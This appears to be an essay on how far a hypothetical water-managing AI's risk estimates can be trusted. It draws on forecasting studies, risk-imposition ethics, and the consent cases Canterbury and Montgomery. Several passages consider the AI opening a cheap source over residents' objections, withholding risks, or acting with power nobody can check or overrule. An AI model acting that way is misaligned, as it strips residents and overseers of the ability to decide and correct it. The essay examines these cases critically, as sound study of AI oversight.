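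The usual yes-or-no scoring didn't reveal the problem. In a simulated strategy game, the more capable models' long-range forecasts improved on that measure, the Brier score, but got worse on a score that covered the whole range of outcomes. Ignorance didn't fully explain the errors either. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the 1980s, it noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

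These errors exaggerated growth, so they don't suggest that an AI would be complacent about water. They also occurred only where rapid growth could suddenly stop, and telling the models that the data were COVID-19 cases reversed the pattern for that disease. But the errors show that a model can improve on common questions while getting worse at the extremes.

Engineers often estimate the risk of a rare accident by breaking it into more common steps. Suppose the water is dangerous only when three safeguards fail on the same day, and tests show that each fails on 1 day in 200. Multiplying gives 1 day in 8 million. But this assumes that the failures are independent, which testing each safeguard separately can't show. If a flood that knocks out all three comes on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, the real risk is 800 times higher.

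Simulation has a similar limit. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model produces a rare harmful output by concentrating samples on partial outputs that seem to be heading towards one. This works because the researchers can run the actual model as often as they like. An AI could likewise simulate the town's water for a million years, but the result would describe the simulated town rather than the real one.

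### When the AI's model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is really the probability of the harm *if the argument behind the calculation is sound*. The theory may be false, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full probability has two parts:

P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm if sound) + P(flawed) × P(harm if flawed)

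Suppose the AI's model puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The total risk is then 0.999 × 0.0000001 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1 in 100,000, which is about a hundred times the model's estimate.

About 99% of this total comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so refining the calculation until it gives 1 in 10 billion would make almost no difference. The AI would do better to look for mistakes, or for evidence that a mistake couldn't be so deadly. If the worst hazard it could have missed would kill 1 in 1,000, the total would be only 1.1 in a million, close to what HSE considers broadly acceptable. The AI's final estimate depends heavily on how likely the model is to be wrong and how deadly a mistake could be, and the AI can judge both only roughly.

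The correction also shrinks the disagreement. The residents' estimate is now a hundred times the AI's instead of ten thousand times. Adding the same allowance for error to the residents' estimate would raise it by 1%.

Ord and colleagues apply their argument to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the argument for the collider's safety is vastly greater, so the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure is useless as a measure of how safe the collider is, though this doesn't mean it is dangerous.

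Since any argument might be flawed, this reasoning could make anything look dangerous. The AI still has to choose a water supply, so it should make the same allowance for error in both options. Its model of the filters could be wrong too, for example if they leach a chemical. The allowance favours filters only if they are less likely to cause unexpected harm, perhaps because many towns have used them for decades. It will be rough, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are unavoidable in risk management when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

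### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose 5,000 towns each have their own water manager, and each manager's model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. About five towns will be in danger. If all the towns use the same AI instead, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that none is in danger and a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them are. The average is five towns either way, but if the shared AI is wrong and the risk is 1 in 100, half a million people die each year.

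Five bad managers would also be easier to catch, because their towns would look different from the others and their colleagues could point out the mistake. Asking a second copy of the AI wouldn't help much. But once someone discovers the AI's mistake, its makers can correct it in every town at once.

Giving copies of a model different roles does little to make their estimates independent. In their ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that different simulated experts running on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same simulated expert running on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. The panel's final agreement was therefore largely between experts running on the same model.

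Models from different companies can share mistakes too. The briefing for that study gave the proportion of victims who pay a ransom and the average payment. Four of the five panellists on GPT-5.1, and four of the five on Claude Opus 4.1, at first multiplied the two, although the question was meant to be about the payment alone. The researchers suspected a problem only because they had human answers, and clearer wording then largely fixed it.

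*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four leading AI systems made similar predictions about the tournament's 104 matches, and that none beat the betting market. The predictions may be similar because the systems used the same public information. Even so, a town that gets the same answer from four AIs has less than four times the evidence that one would provide.

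### Estimating a danger one profits from

The AI's estimate deserves less trust if the AI, or the company that made it, gains when the answer is "safe". As the previous section described, toxicologists who worked for industry were more optimistic about chemicals than their colleagues elsewhere. A company that sells water management also benefits from a low risk estimate, because it can then offer the town cheaper water.

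This can distort the estimate even if nobody lies. The company might try five defensible models, which put the yearly risk at 1 in 10 million, 1 in 3 million, 1 in 1 million, 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 340,000. If the company publishes only the lowest figure, it reports about a thirtieth of the average risk, and every step of the published calculation may be correct. An outside reviewer who saw only that calculation would have no reason to object.

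Training could build a similar bias into the AI itself. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting models with five scoring rules, each of which in theory gives the best expected score to an honest probability. The models had fairly similar accuracy but differed in calibration and in the kinds of errors they made. The experiment didn't test a reward for saving the town money, but if switching between rules that all reward honesty can change a model's errors, such a reward could well push the AI's risk estimates down.

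In Murray and colleagues' study, Claude estimated dangers from AI, and its estimates were lower than the human experts'. The evidence doesn't support reading this as self-interest, because in Lorenz and Fritz's version another Claude model estimated larger increases than the humans did.

The sensible precaution is to have someone who gains nothing from using the cheap source make or check the estimate. Another AI can help if it has a different maker and doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

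### What would show that the AI is calibrated?

An AI's record of good calibration is evidence only about the kinds of questions it was tested on. Well-calibrated forecasts about elections and football don't show that an AI understands groundwater, and the scientists in Cumbria had good data, but for a different type of soil. The record also has to cover the probabilities that the AI will act on. To check whether events given a 1 in 1,000 chance happen that often, a tester needs 10,000 such forecasts just to expect ten events, and chance alone could easily change that count to seven or thirteen.

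Calibration is also not enough. If one town in ten has a poisoned well, an AI that gives every town a 10% risk is calibrated, but it could never identify the town in danger. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with a forecaster who only knows how often such events happen overall. It also measures calibration separately from resolution (whether the forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones). The water AI would need to do well on both, and an independent body would need to record its estimates in advance and score all of them.

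For a risk of 1 in 10 million, nobody can produce a record showing that an AI's estimates are calibrated, so the AI's makers shouldn't call them calibrated. At most, they can offer evidence about each step, a good argument connecting the steps, and an honest allowance for the argument being wrong.

Defenders of the AI can fairly reply that people's estimates rarely pass these tests either. The residents have no scored record of estimating deaths from water. On the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard, the general public's median forecast fell from 2nd to 22nd place in a year, mostly because AI overtook it. Experts have trouble too. Murray and colleagues checked whether each of their nine experts gave wider ranges for estimates that were further from the group's. Some did, but for one expert the correlation was only 0.08.

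This is a good reason not to reject the AI's estimate in favour of one with even less support, but it doesn't justify taking 1 in 10 million at face value. With the allowance for error in the example above, the AI should expect a death in the town about every ten years instead of every thousand, so filters that looked like a waste of money may be worth buying.

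## By whose evidence is a risk imposition wrong?

Suppose the AI in the water example has properly allowed for error, and its estimate is as good as anyone's could be. A resident may still object that nobody has the right to put her at risk. Many philosophers think people have a right not to be put at risk. They then have to explain which risks violate that right, and whose information should be used to measure them.

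### A right that forbids too much

The case for a right against risk imposition often starts with Russian roulette. A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the neighbour never finds out, yet the man has wronged his neighbour, and a bystander would have been justified in using force to stop him. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, compares this with making toast, which creates a tiny chance of a fire that kills the neighbour. The problem of paralysis is that if every such chance violates the right, then the right forbids almost everything people do.

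Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked how slight a probability of harm is enough to violate someone's rights. He saw a problem with setting a threshold. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, and a theory that sets no minimum size for harms that are certain has no principled way to set a minimum probability for harms that are uncertain. A threshold also permits too much. If it is 1 in 500,000, a man may play Russian roulette on his neighbour as long as he first picks his gun at random from 100,000 six-shooters, only one of which is loaded, with a single bullet, because the chance of a shot is then 1 in 600,000.

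Nozick also considered allowing risky acts if compensation is paid, either to the people who get hurt or to everyone exposed. People who are killed can't be compensated, so for deadly risks he thought it might be best to pay everyone exposed. But the size of the payment depends on the risk estimate. If the town values preventing a death at £2 million, each resident would be owed £0.20 a year for the unfiltered water by the AI's estimate and £2,000 a year by the residents' estimate.

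According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson answers the paralysis problem by arguing that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden, so no one has a veto. It is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, one person may drive past another's house because the other may do the same. People can also exchange different kinds of risk.

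The residents can't expose the AI to a similar risk in return, because it doesn't drink water. Any exchange has to be between people, so it matters who gets the savings. If the switch takes £50 a year off each resident's bill, the residents gain something for their risk, but if the operating company keeps the money, they don't. Even with lower bills, nobody can apply Hansson's test without choosing a risk estimate, since £50 is far more than enough to compensate for a risk valued at 20p and far too little for one valued at £2,000.

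### Two drives through a village

On Monday a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes are dangerously worn. She thinks he just wants to sell her new ones, and drives home through a village. The brakes hold. By Friday she has changed her mind, and a good garage has fitted and tested new brakes. They fail at the village crossing that evening because of a flaw that no test would have found. The same pedestrian is on the crossing both evenings. A car hit him when he was a child, and he believes any car that comes near him is quite likely to kill him.

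Whether the driver acted wrongly depends on the standpoint from which one measures the risk:

| Standpoint | Monday: worn brakes hold | Friday: new brakes fail |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Permissible | Wrong |
| The driver's beliefs | Permissible | Permissible |
| The pedestrian's beliefs | Wrong | Wrong |
| The evidence | Wrong | Permissible |

Judging by the facts excuses Monday's driver because she was lucky. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) describes a similar case. A man picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at his companion and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, so the companion was never in danger, but the man still shouldn't have done it. Steigleder concludes that whether an action is wrong depends on what a reasonable person would have had to assume beforehand.

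If we judge the risk by the driver's beliefs, she is also excused on Monday, this time because she ignored the mechanic. If we judge it by the fearful pedestrian's beliefs, no one may drive through the village, which brings back paralysis. And if he were very trusting instead, a drunk would be allowed to speed past him. This counts against judging the risk by the victim's beliefs, although the pedestrian might still be entitled to some say over the traffic.

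That leaves the evidence, and most of the philosophers in this section judge risks by some version of it. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a rival view. Contractualists hold that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, and the paper argues that the strength of a person's complaint should depend on the objective risk of harm rather than the risk given what people know. On Friday the flawed brakes presumably made the objective risk high, which would give the pedestrian a strong complaint. But the driver couldn't have known the risk was high, so she couldn't have used that fact to decide whether to drive.

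### Which cases count?

Evidence about risk often comes as a frequency, which depends on the cases one counts. Philosophers call the problem of choosing those cases the reference class problem. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, imagines a country where people walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year and 365 serious accidents result, one per million hours. The owner of Faustus, a Pit Bull, wants to know how risky it is to walk him. She could count all dogs, only Pit Bulls, or only good-natured Pit Bulls that experienced owners keep on a leash in crowded cities. The narrower classes resemble Faustus more closely but contain fewer walks, and perhaps nobody has collected figures for them.

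Burri argues that even someone who knows which factors matter will usually lack data on some of them, and that a conscientious reasoner would then often refuse to give a figure for this particular dog. The owner might guess instead. In Burri's illustration, she multiplies the national rate by ten for the breed and by two for the crowded city, then divides by five for her experience, by two for the dog's temperament and by two for the leash. These adjustments cancel, so she ends up with the national rate again. If the breed really multiplies the risk by a thousand, her answer is a hundred times too low. She also has no evidence to convince anyone else that her adjustments are right.

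The water AI has the same problem. Its town belongs to the class of all towns with unfiltered water, but also to the smaller class of towns downstream of an old tannery. Sometimes a ceiling on the risk is enough, and no exact figure is needed. Burri gives the example of Lisa, an experienced handler who walks a friendly Labrador on a leash in the countryside. Everything about her walks makes them safer than average, so her risk is no higher than the national rate. The AI could use the average for unfiltered sources as a ceiling only if everything known about the town's source made it safer than average, and the tannery is at least one known factor that raises the risk.

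### What the AI ought to have known

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argues that a shortage of data is only part of the difficulty. Steigleder explains part of Perry's view with the example of a toxin in workplace air that, at a certain dose, makes about 25% of exposed men ill. If the illness depends entirely on a trait that a quarter of them have, workers who have it will get ill and the rest won't. The 25% describes the group, and people apply it to an individual only because they don't know whether he has the trait.

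Now suppose a £10 blood test would reveal the trait, but the employer doesn't buy it. For a worker who has the trait, the risk is 25% given what the employer knows and 100% given what the employer could easily have found out. More chemistry won't settle which of these risks the employer imposed. Perry argues that, for moral purposes, the answer depends on what someone in the employer's position ought to have known, which is itself a moral question. Reeves (2015) similarly treats "risk imposition" as a normative idea in *Standard Threats*, which argues that human rights largely protect people against risks rather than harm as such.

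Steigleder points out that some toxins instead weaken everyone they reach, so that each person is more likely to get ill if something else goes wrong later. Exposure to these toxins makes each worker's situation more dangerous regardless of what anyone knows, and Perry came to accept this. But how much risk the employer has to answer for would still depend on what the employer should have found out.

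If Perry is right, the AI's duties to the residents begin before it has estimated the risk, because they include investigating it properly. Suppose the AI reached its estimate of 1 in 10 million without sampling the water near the tannery, although any competent manager would have sampled it. The AI then can't defend the switch by citing that estimate, because the relevant figure is the one the samples would have supported. Perry's argument doesn't determine how many samples are enough. A reasonable answer would depend on what they cost and how many people drink the water, so an AI that can run tests cheaply and serves 5,000 towns should run more of them.

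### The gravest description

John Oberdiek (*Imposing Risk*, reviewed by Kenneth Simons in Jotwell, 2018) gives a fuller account, which he calls epistemic contractualism. He holds that people have a moral duty to characterise the risks they impose in a way that they can justify to others, including those who bear the risks. He judges a risk by the evidence that a reasonable person would rely on after taking reasonable care to investigate. Rowe (2021), in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm*, calls this a subjective account because it refers to someone's evidence, but Monday's driver couldn't satisfy it just by disbelieving the mechanic.

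Oberdiek also says that when a risk can be described in several ways, we should use the gravest description. For example, the risk of mining in West Virginia is the risk that miners face, not the lower risk for everyone who lives in coal country. Simons agrees about the miners but asks where the rule stops, since miners who are inattentive, already ill or choose not to use safety equipment face a higher risk than miners in general.

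The water example shows how much depends on this. The AI's average would be the same however the town's total risk was divided among the residents:

| Who bears the whole risk | Yearly chance of death for each of them |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 residents equally | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 residents with weak immune systems | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 transplant patients | 1 in 10,000 (HSE's limit for the public) |
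| 1 patient with a rare disease | 1 in 1,000 |

If a single patient bears the whole risk, that patient's chance of death is the same as the one the residents feared for everyone. The AI's average would be correct, but it would not give that patient a justification for the risk.

Perry's argument suggests how specific a risk description should be. If the AI knows that ten residents are transplant patients, or could easily find out, it shouldn't describe their risk by the town's average. If nobody could identify the vulnerable residents, the average may be the most that anyone can honestly tell them. Using the gravest description of the risk needn't rule out the cheap water source, since the AI could send bottled water to the ten homes.

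Simons's other main objection is that Oberdiek treats those who impose risks and those who bear them as separate groups, although most people do both. A rule that uses the gravest description of every risk may be too restrictive for drivers, who endanger one another and all benefit from the roads. He accepts that the rule has more force for a pedestrian who never drives. The town's residents are in the pedestrian's position, because the AI endangers them and they can't endanger it.

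He also notes that Oberdiek doesn't argue for making responsibility depend on fault. Judged by the evidence, the driver did nothing wrong on Friday, but she might still owe the pedestrian compensation, because the law sometimes requires it even of people who were careful. The AI's operator could likewise owe something to a victim's family even if the switch was reasonable.

### Evidence that the residents don't have

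An AI may hold thousands of water samples, medical records and data from other towns, while the residents know only what they have seen and heard. If evidence determines whether imposing a risk is wrong, this advantage can count for or against the AI. A human manager who misses a pattern in a million sensor readings may be blameless, but an AI that misses it probably isn't, because reasonable care depends partly on what an agent can do. The AI's data may also justify an action that looks reckless to everyone in town.

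But "the evidence" can support two answers, because the right allowance for error depends on what one knows. A sensible resident who knows nothing about the AI's methods might think there is a 1 in 100 chance that it has missed a hazard that kills 1 in 1,000 people, which puts her risk at about 1 in 100,000. The AI, which ran the tests, may reasonably put her risk at 1 in 10 million. Neither has made a mistake. Judging a risk by evidence rather than belief narrows disagreement by removing unreasonable fears, but these two estimates would remain a factor of a hundred apart.

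The view usually refers to the evidence available to the person acting, which favours using the AI's estimate. Oberdiek's demand for justification complicates this. If a justification only has to be sound, a sound calculation is enough even if nobody outside the company has seen it. But Faustus's owner could also insist that her private adjustments were sound. Burri reports that many dog owners are convinced their dog would never attack anyone, and warns that people who want to do something tend to judge it safe.

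The AI should have reasons that somebody competent could check on the residents' behalf. Requiring that every resident be able to check them would be too strict. Most bus passengers can't check the brakes, but nobody wrongs them by driving the bus. They can rely on it because a mechanic who doesn't work for the bus company can inspect it. This standard would also work for evidence in medical records, which an auditor could read but the neighbours couldn't.

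A good track record can sometimes replace a checkable reason. Passengers might trust a brake sensor that nobody could explain if it had been right a million times. The town can't treat the AI's estimate this way, because a record long enough to support it would take 3,000 years. If nobody can check the reasoning either, the residents have only the AI's word that the water is safe, which doesn't justify exposing them to the risk. The AI needs less support for caution, because if it wants to keep the filters for reasons it can't explain, the residents may waste some money, but their safety doesn't depend on a claim they can't check.

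### Accurate but unchecked

A resident who never gets ill may still want to know what the AI did wrong by exposing her. Oberdiek answers that risk removes safe options, just as hidden traps in a field leave her fewer safe places to walk even if she never steps on one. Simons doubts that this is always the problem. He imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, which could cause fatal bleeding at any time. Nothing the patient does will make the bleeding more likely, so no choice has become more dangerous than another, but the surgeon has still done the patient a serious wrong.

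Maheshwari and Nyholm look instead at the power of the person who imposes the risk. They draw on the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which freedom means not living at someone else's mercy. An enslaved man with a kind master may do whatever he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could change his mind. Similarly, they argue, a risk imposition is dominating when someone can expose others to danger at will and with impunity, and those people can't control it. This can be so even if the person is unlikely to use that power badly.

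Their main example is the testing of self-driving cars in Chandler. Companies had moved their tests to Arizona to avoid stricter rules in states such as California. No law required anyone to consult the residents, and the decisions were so technical that the residents could hardly oversee them.

On this view, an AI with a perfect risk estimate could still wrong the town. If it can change the water source any night and nobody can stop it or hold its operator responsible, the residents depend on it to keep judging well, as the enslaved man depends on his master's kindness. Buying filters wouldn't solve this, because the AI could remove them next week. Deferring to the residents' estimate wouldn't solve it either if the AI or its operator could stop deferring at will. Even if the AI has no whims, the residents could still be subject to those of the company that can retrain it.

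As a remedy, Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest letting affected people take part in decisions and contest them. They would also add to Hansson's test the condition that the exchange of risks must not involve domination. An elected water board with the expertise to question the AI and the power to overrule it would answer much of their complaint, even if the AI normally acted on its own estimate. Their argument therefore concerns who should control the AI, and it gives little reason to prefer either side's estimate of the risk.

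They discuss the objection that someone who throws a frisbee in a park also exposes strangers to a risk at will. They reply that this may involve some domination, but the benefits of letting people play can outweigh it. This reply weakens their theory, because elsewhere they write that domination is likely to make a risk imposition impermissible regardless of its benefits. If benefits can excuse the frisbee player, the water company will argue that £50 a year for everyone excuses the AI. A better reply is probably the one they give when discussing dependence, that domination is a matter of degree and is worse when people can't easily leave. A picnicker can move to another part of the park, but few people can do without the town's water.

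### Does a death need explaining?

Smith thinks philosophers have been measuring the wrong thing. With enough revolvers, roulette becomes less likely to kill the neighbour than making toast, but roulette is still wrong and making toast is still fine. Intention doesn't explain the difference. Suppose the man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he plays the 100,000-revolver version on his neighbour. He wants only the toast, not to endanger anyone, but he acts about as badly as before. If he instead makes toast purely in the hope of endangering the neighbour, he is a nasty man, but it would be wrong to break his fingers to stop him.

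Smith argues that the cases differ in how much explanation a death would need. The bullet has to be in some chamber, so if the gun fires, nothing further needs explaining, just as no lottery result needs more explanation than any other. If making toast kills the neighbour, people will ask whether there was faulty wiring or a gas leak, and why nobody raised the alarm. Smith calls risk measured this way normic risk. It is high when the harm would be a normal outcome of the action, however rarely it happens, and low when the harm would require something abnormal. He proposes that people have a right against high normic risk. He tentatively suggests that this is because a person isn't fully responsible for harm that their action causes only with some outside interference.

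How this applies to the town depends on how the water would kill. If the source always carries a parasite in varying amounts, and the amount in a glass is occasionally fatal, then death is one of the normal outcomes of drinking the water. The AI would be playing roulette on all 10,000 residents, with a 1 in 10 million chance of death for each. But if the water is clean unless a flood, a broken alarm and a sleeping engineer coincide, a death would need a special explanation, as with toast. The AI might then violate nobody's rights, even if the probability of death were the same.

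This is an advantage of Smith's proposal, because the residents can ask a sensible question that can't be settled by the AI's figure. They may reasonably object more to a parasite in every glass than to a remote chance of three failures. But the proposal can excuse too much. Smith describes a chemical dumped in a river above a million people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, so that the chance of harming at least one is about 63%. If fences and trespass laws keep people from the water, any injury would need explaining, and on his view the dumping may violate no one's rights. In the mirror case, an AI could expect ten deaths a year and violate no one's rights, provided each death required some unusual failure. Smith replies that people who find such results unacceptable should look beyond individual rights. He also mentions that one could accept a right against a high probability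 of harm alongside the normic one.

Smith's test may also bring back the problem of paralysis. Filtered water contains traces of chemicals too, in amounts that vary from day to day. If the highest normal amount could kill one very frail person in a billion, that death would need no special explanation, so supplying filtered water would violate the right. Car exhaust raises the same problem. The test works well for toasters and guns, where it is clear whether something has gone wrong, but many pollutants cause harm even when everything works as it should.

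Normalcy also depends on what one knows. Smith understands probability as relative to evidence, and he admits that it can be hard to decide how much to include in the description of an action. A death from chromium would seem bizarre to an AI that has never heard of the tannery, but not to an old resident who remembers the tannery emptying its vats into the stream.

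## What if people accept or refuse a risk because they misjudge it?

Most objections to imposing a risk on people lose their force if they agree to it. A resident who chose the cheap water can't easily complain that the AI decided for her. But her choice depended partly on how dangerous she thought the water was, and she may have been wrong.

### The man on the bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. The officer overrides the man's mistaken belief about the bridge to serve an aim the man already has.

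Someone who wants the AI to act on its own estimate can also use this argument. The frightened residents want to stay alive and pay less for water. If the unfiltered source would let them do both, an AI that opens it over their protests is arguably doing what they want.

But Mill applied this argument only to cases where the harm is certain. If there is only a danger, he thought the officer should warn the man and then let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think, because only the man himself can judge whether his motive for crossing is worth the risk. The water is a danger rather than a certain harm, since even at a 1 in 1,000 risk each resident has a 99.9% chance of surviving the year.

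But Mill's reason doesn't fully support his rule. The man knows best how much he wants to reach the other side, but he may not know how likely the bridge is to collapse. Suppose he would accept any risk below 1 in 1,000. The officer tells him that the risk is 1 in 10, but he still believes it is 1 in a million. He and the officer disagree only about the risk. Mill seems to assume that people believe the warnings they get.

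### When is a mistaken choice voluntary?

In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. Misinformation reduces it, as do alcohol and compulsion. For example, a man who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs thinking it is salt hasn't chosen to eat arsenic.

Feinberg imagines a patient, Mr Roe, who asks for a drug that his doctor says will harm him. If Roe replies that the drug is harmless, he is mistaken about a medical fact, and Feinberg thinks the state may stop him because he hasn't chosen to take a harmful drug. If Roe instead replies that the pleasure is worth the risk, and the drug is about as dangerous as smoking, Feinberg thinks the state should leave him alone.

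Stopping someone to check whether they understand a risk is soft paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* illustrates it with a version of Mill's example in which a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and can't be warned because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even if he does know.

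Richard Arneson, in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), calls Feinberg's position "a very severe hedging" of Mill's ban on paternalism. The position would permit a great deal of paternalism if every mistake about a risk made a choice involuntary. The students in Oregon thought that tornadoes killed far more people than they do and strokes far fewer, so anyone with better statistics would have been allowed to dictate where they lived and what they ate.

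Feinberg limits this in two ways. He says that even a largely involuntary choice should stand unless there is good reason to think it dangerous, so a drunk may walk home along a safe road. When someone's choice looks so self-destructive that others may step in, he wants an impartial tribunal to hear evidence that the choice is voluntary. The AI shouldn't be that tribunal, because the residents dispute its estimate.

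His first limit distinguishes the two water towns, although residents of both act on a false belief. The frightened residents refuse the cheap source, but the AI estimates that the filtered water won't hurt them, so soft paternalism gives it no reason to interfere. The trusting residents accept the source, and the AI expects this to kill ten of them a year.

### What a doctor has to tell

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in medicine for decades. They mostly leave the risk estimate to the doctor and the decision to the patient, which raises the question of what the doctor must tell the patient.

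The classic American case is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). In 1959 a 19-year-old FBI clerk with back pain had spinal surgery. His mother asked the surgeon, William Spence, whether the operation was serious, and he said it was no more serious than any other. The day after the operation the patient fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. He still needed crutches nine years later. Spence testified that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis even without a fall, and that telling patients so might deter them from surgery they needed.

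The court held that doctors must disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's situation, would probably consider it when deciding on the treatment. The court left it to a jury to decide whether a 1% risk was material.

The leading British case is the Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and just over five feet tall. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and in 9–10% of their vaginal births the baby's shoulders get stuck. When that happens, the chance of a nerve injury to the baby's arm is about 0.2%, and that of cerebral palsy or death from lack of oxygen is below 0.1%. Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan didn't mention the risk of stuck shoulders, because she thought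 a grave injury very unlikely and expected women who heard of the risk to ask for caesareans, which she believed were not in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy.

Nobody disputed the figures. Two Scottish courts had ruled for the health board because the chance of a grave injury to the baby was tiny. The Supreme Court said they had looked at the wrong risk. A baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth is an emergency in itself, with frightening procedures and dangers for the mother, so McLellan should have told Montgomery about the 9–10% risk of this and discussed a caesarean.

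The British test is also wider than the American one. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would care about it, or if the doctor knows or should know that *this* patient would. The judges added that a risk's probability alone doesn't determine whether it is material.

By this standard, expecting the frightened residents to overreact wouldn't justify the AI in opening the cheap source without telling them. McLellan kept silent for much the same reason. Both courts let doctors withhold information that would itself seriously harm a patient's health, but not information that might lead the patient to an unwelcome choice. The AI would have to disclose a risk of 1 in 10 million even if a reasonable person would ignore it, because it knows that these residents, with their exaggerated fear, wouldn't.

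### Saying no and saying yes

The law is much more tolerant of a mistaken refusal than of a mistaken agreement. English courts have held that a competent adult may refuse treatment for any reason or none, even if she will die without it. A patient who turns down a safe operation because she believes that anaesthetics usually kill doesn't have to show that she is right.

Practical Ethics' *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors* (2024) describes Sudiksha Thirumalesh, a 19-year-old with a rare mitochondrial disease who had spent over a year in intensive care. Her doctors said that she was dying and proposed palliative care. She didn't believe them and wanted to try an experimental treatment in North America. A judge ruled that she was unable to decide because she couldn't weigh information that she didn't believe. She died about five weeks later. Three Court of Appeal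 judges overturned that ruling in *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran and another -v- Sudiksha Thirumalesh and another* (2024). They held that disbelief may show that a patient can't understand or weigh what doctors say, but it doesn't always.

So a patient can be wrong about the central fact and still have the right to decide, though Feinberg would not grant Mr Roe that right. But University Hospital Southampton's *Needle phobia* describes a woman in obstructed labour who wanted a caesarean but was too terrified of needles to accept the injection. The judge found that her phobia stopped her from weighing the information at all, and so removed her capacity to refuse. Fear that only makes someone's estimate too high doesn't remove capacity, although the two kinds of fear must be hard to tell apart in practice.

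A mistake about risk invalidates agreement more easily than refusal. The D.C. Circuit observed that uninformed consent doesn't authorize a surgeon to operate. Consent permits an act that would otherwise be an assault, and it plausibly permits only what the patient understood. A refusal doesn't permit anything, so it can be valid even if it rests on false beliefs.

But in law, a patient who underestimates a risk can still give valid consent. Doctors have to take reasonable care to make patients aware of the risks, and they can't make patients believe them. If Spence had clearly explained the 1% risk and the clerk had privately thought "not me", the consent would probably have been valid. When consent is invalid, it is usually because the doctor kept something back.

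### Does the asymmetry apply to water?

Under the medical rule, the frightened town's refusal stands and the AI keeps the filters. In the trusting town, the residents' agreement counts for little until the AI has told them its estimate. If they still want the cheap source after hearing it, their agreement is informed, but the AI may not be obliged to act on it. Lady Hale, one of the judges in Montgomery's case, noted that a patient can't force a doctor to provide treatment the doctor considers futile or inappropriate.

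Both towns therefore get filtered water, but the medical rule doesn't always favor the safer option. It protects people from having things done to them, whether or not those things are dangerous. Suppose a third town already drinks from a well that the AI believes kills 1 in 1,000 residents a year. The AI wants to add a disinfectant, but the residents refuse because they wrongly think it is poisonous. The medical rule would respect their refusal, and ten people a year would die.

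It is also unclear what counts as doing something to people when the decision is about their water supply. A surgeon can choose not to operate, but the AI has to send some kind of water through the pipes. If the present supply were treated as the neutral option, the residents' rights would depend on which source the town happened to use first.

Another difference is that the frightened town's choice uses money that could prevent deaths elsewhere, while a patient who refuses an operation mainly endangers herself. If the cheap source would save £50 per resident a year, the town spends £500,000 a year on filters that the AI expects to prevent one death in a thousand years. At £2 million per death prevented, the same money spent elsewhere would prevent one death every four years. A town may be entitled to spend its own money this way, but that claim is weaker than a patient's right to refuse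 surgery, and no single resident can make it on behalf of the rest.

### Correcting beliefs but not aims

The medical division of labour suggests that, in general, the AI should correct people's beliefs but not try to change their aims. Feinberg lists what a person should consider before taking a risk: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the activity is to achieve its goal, how much that goal is worth, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. An AI may well know more than the residents about the probabilities and the alternatives, but only the residents can say what the goal is worth to them.

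The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism calls it "weak paternalism" to interfere with people's mistaken means to their ends, but not with the ends themselves. A weak paternalist would restrain a man who jumps out of a window because he thinks he will float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous.

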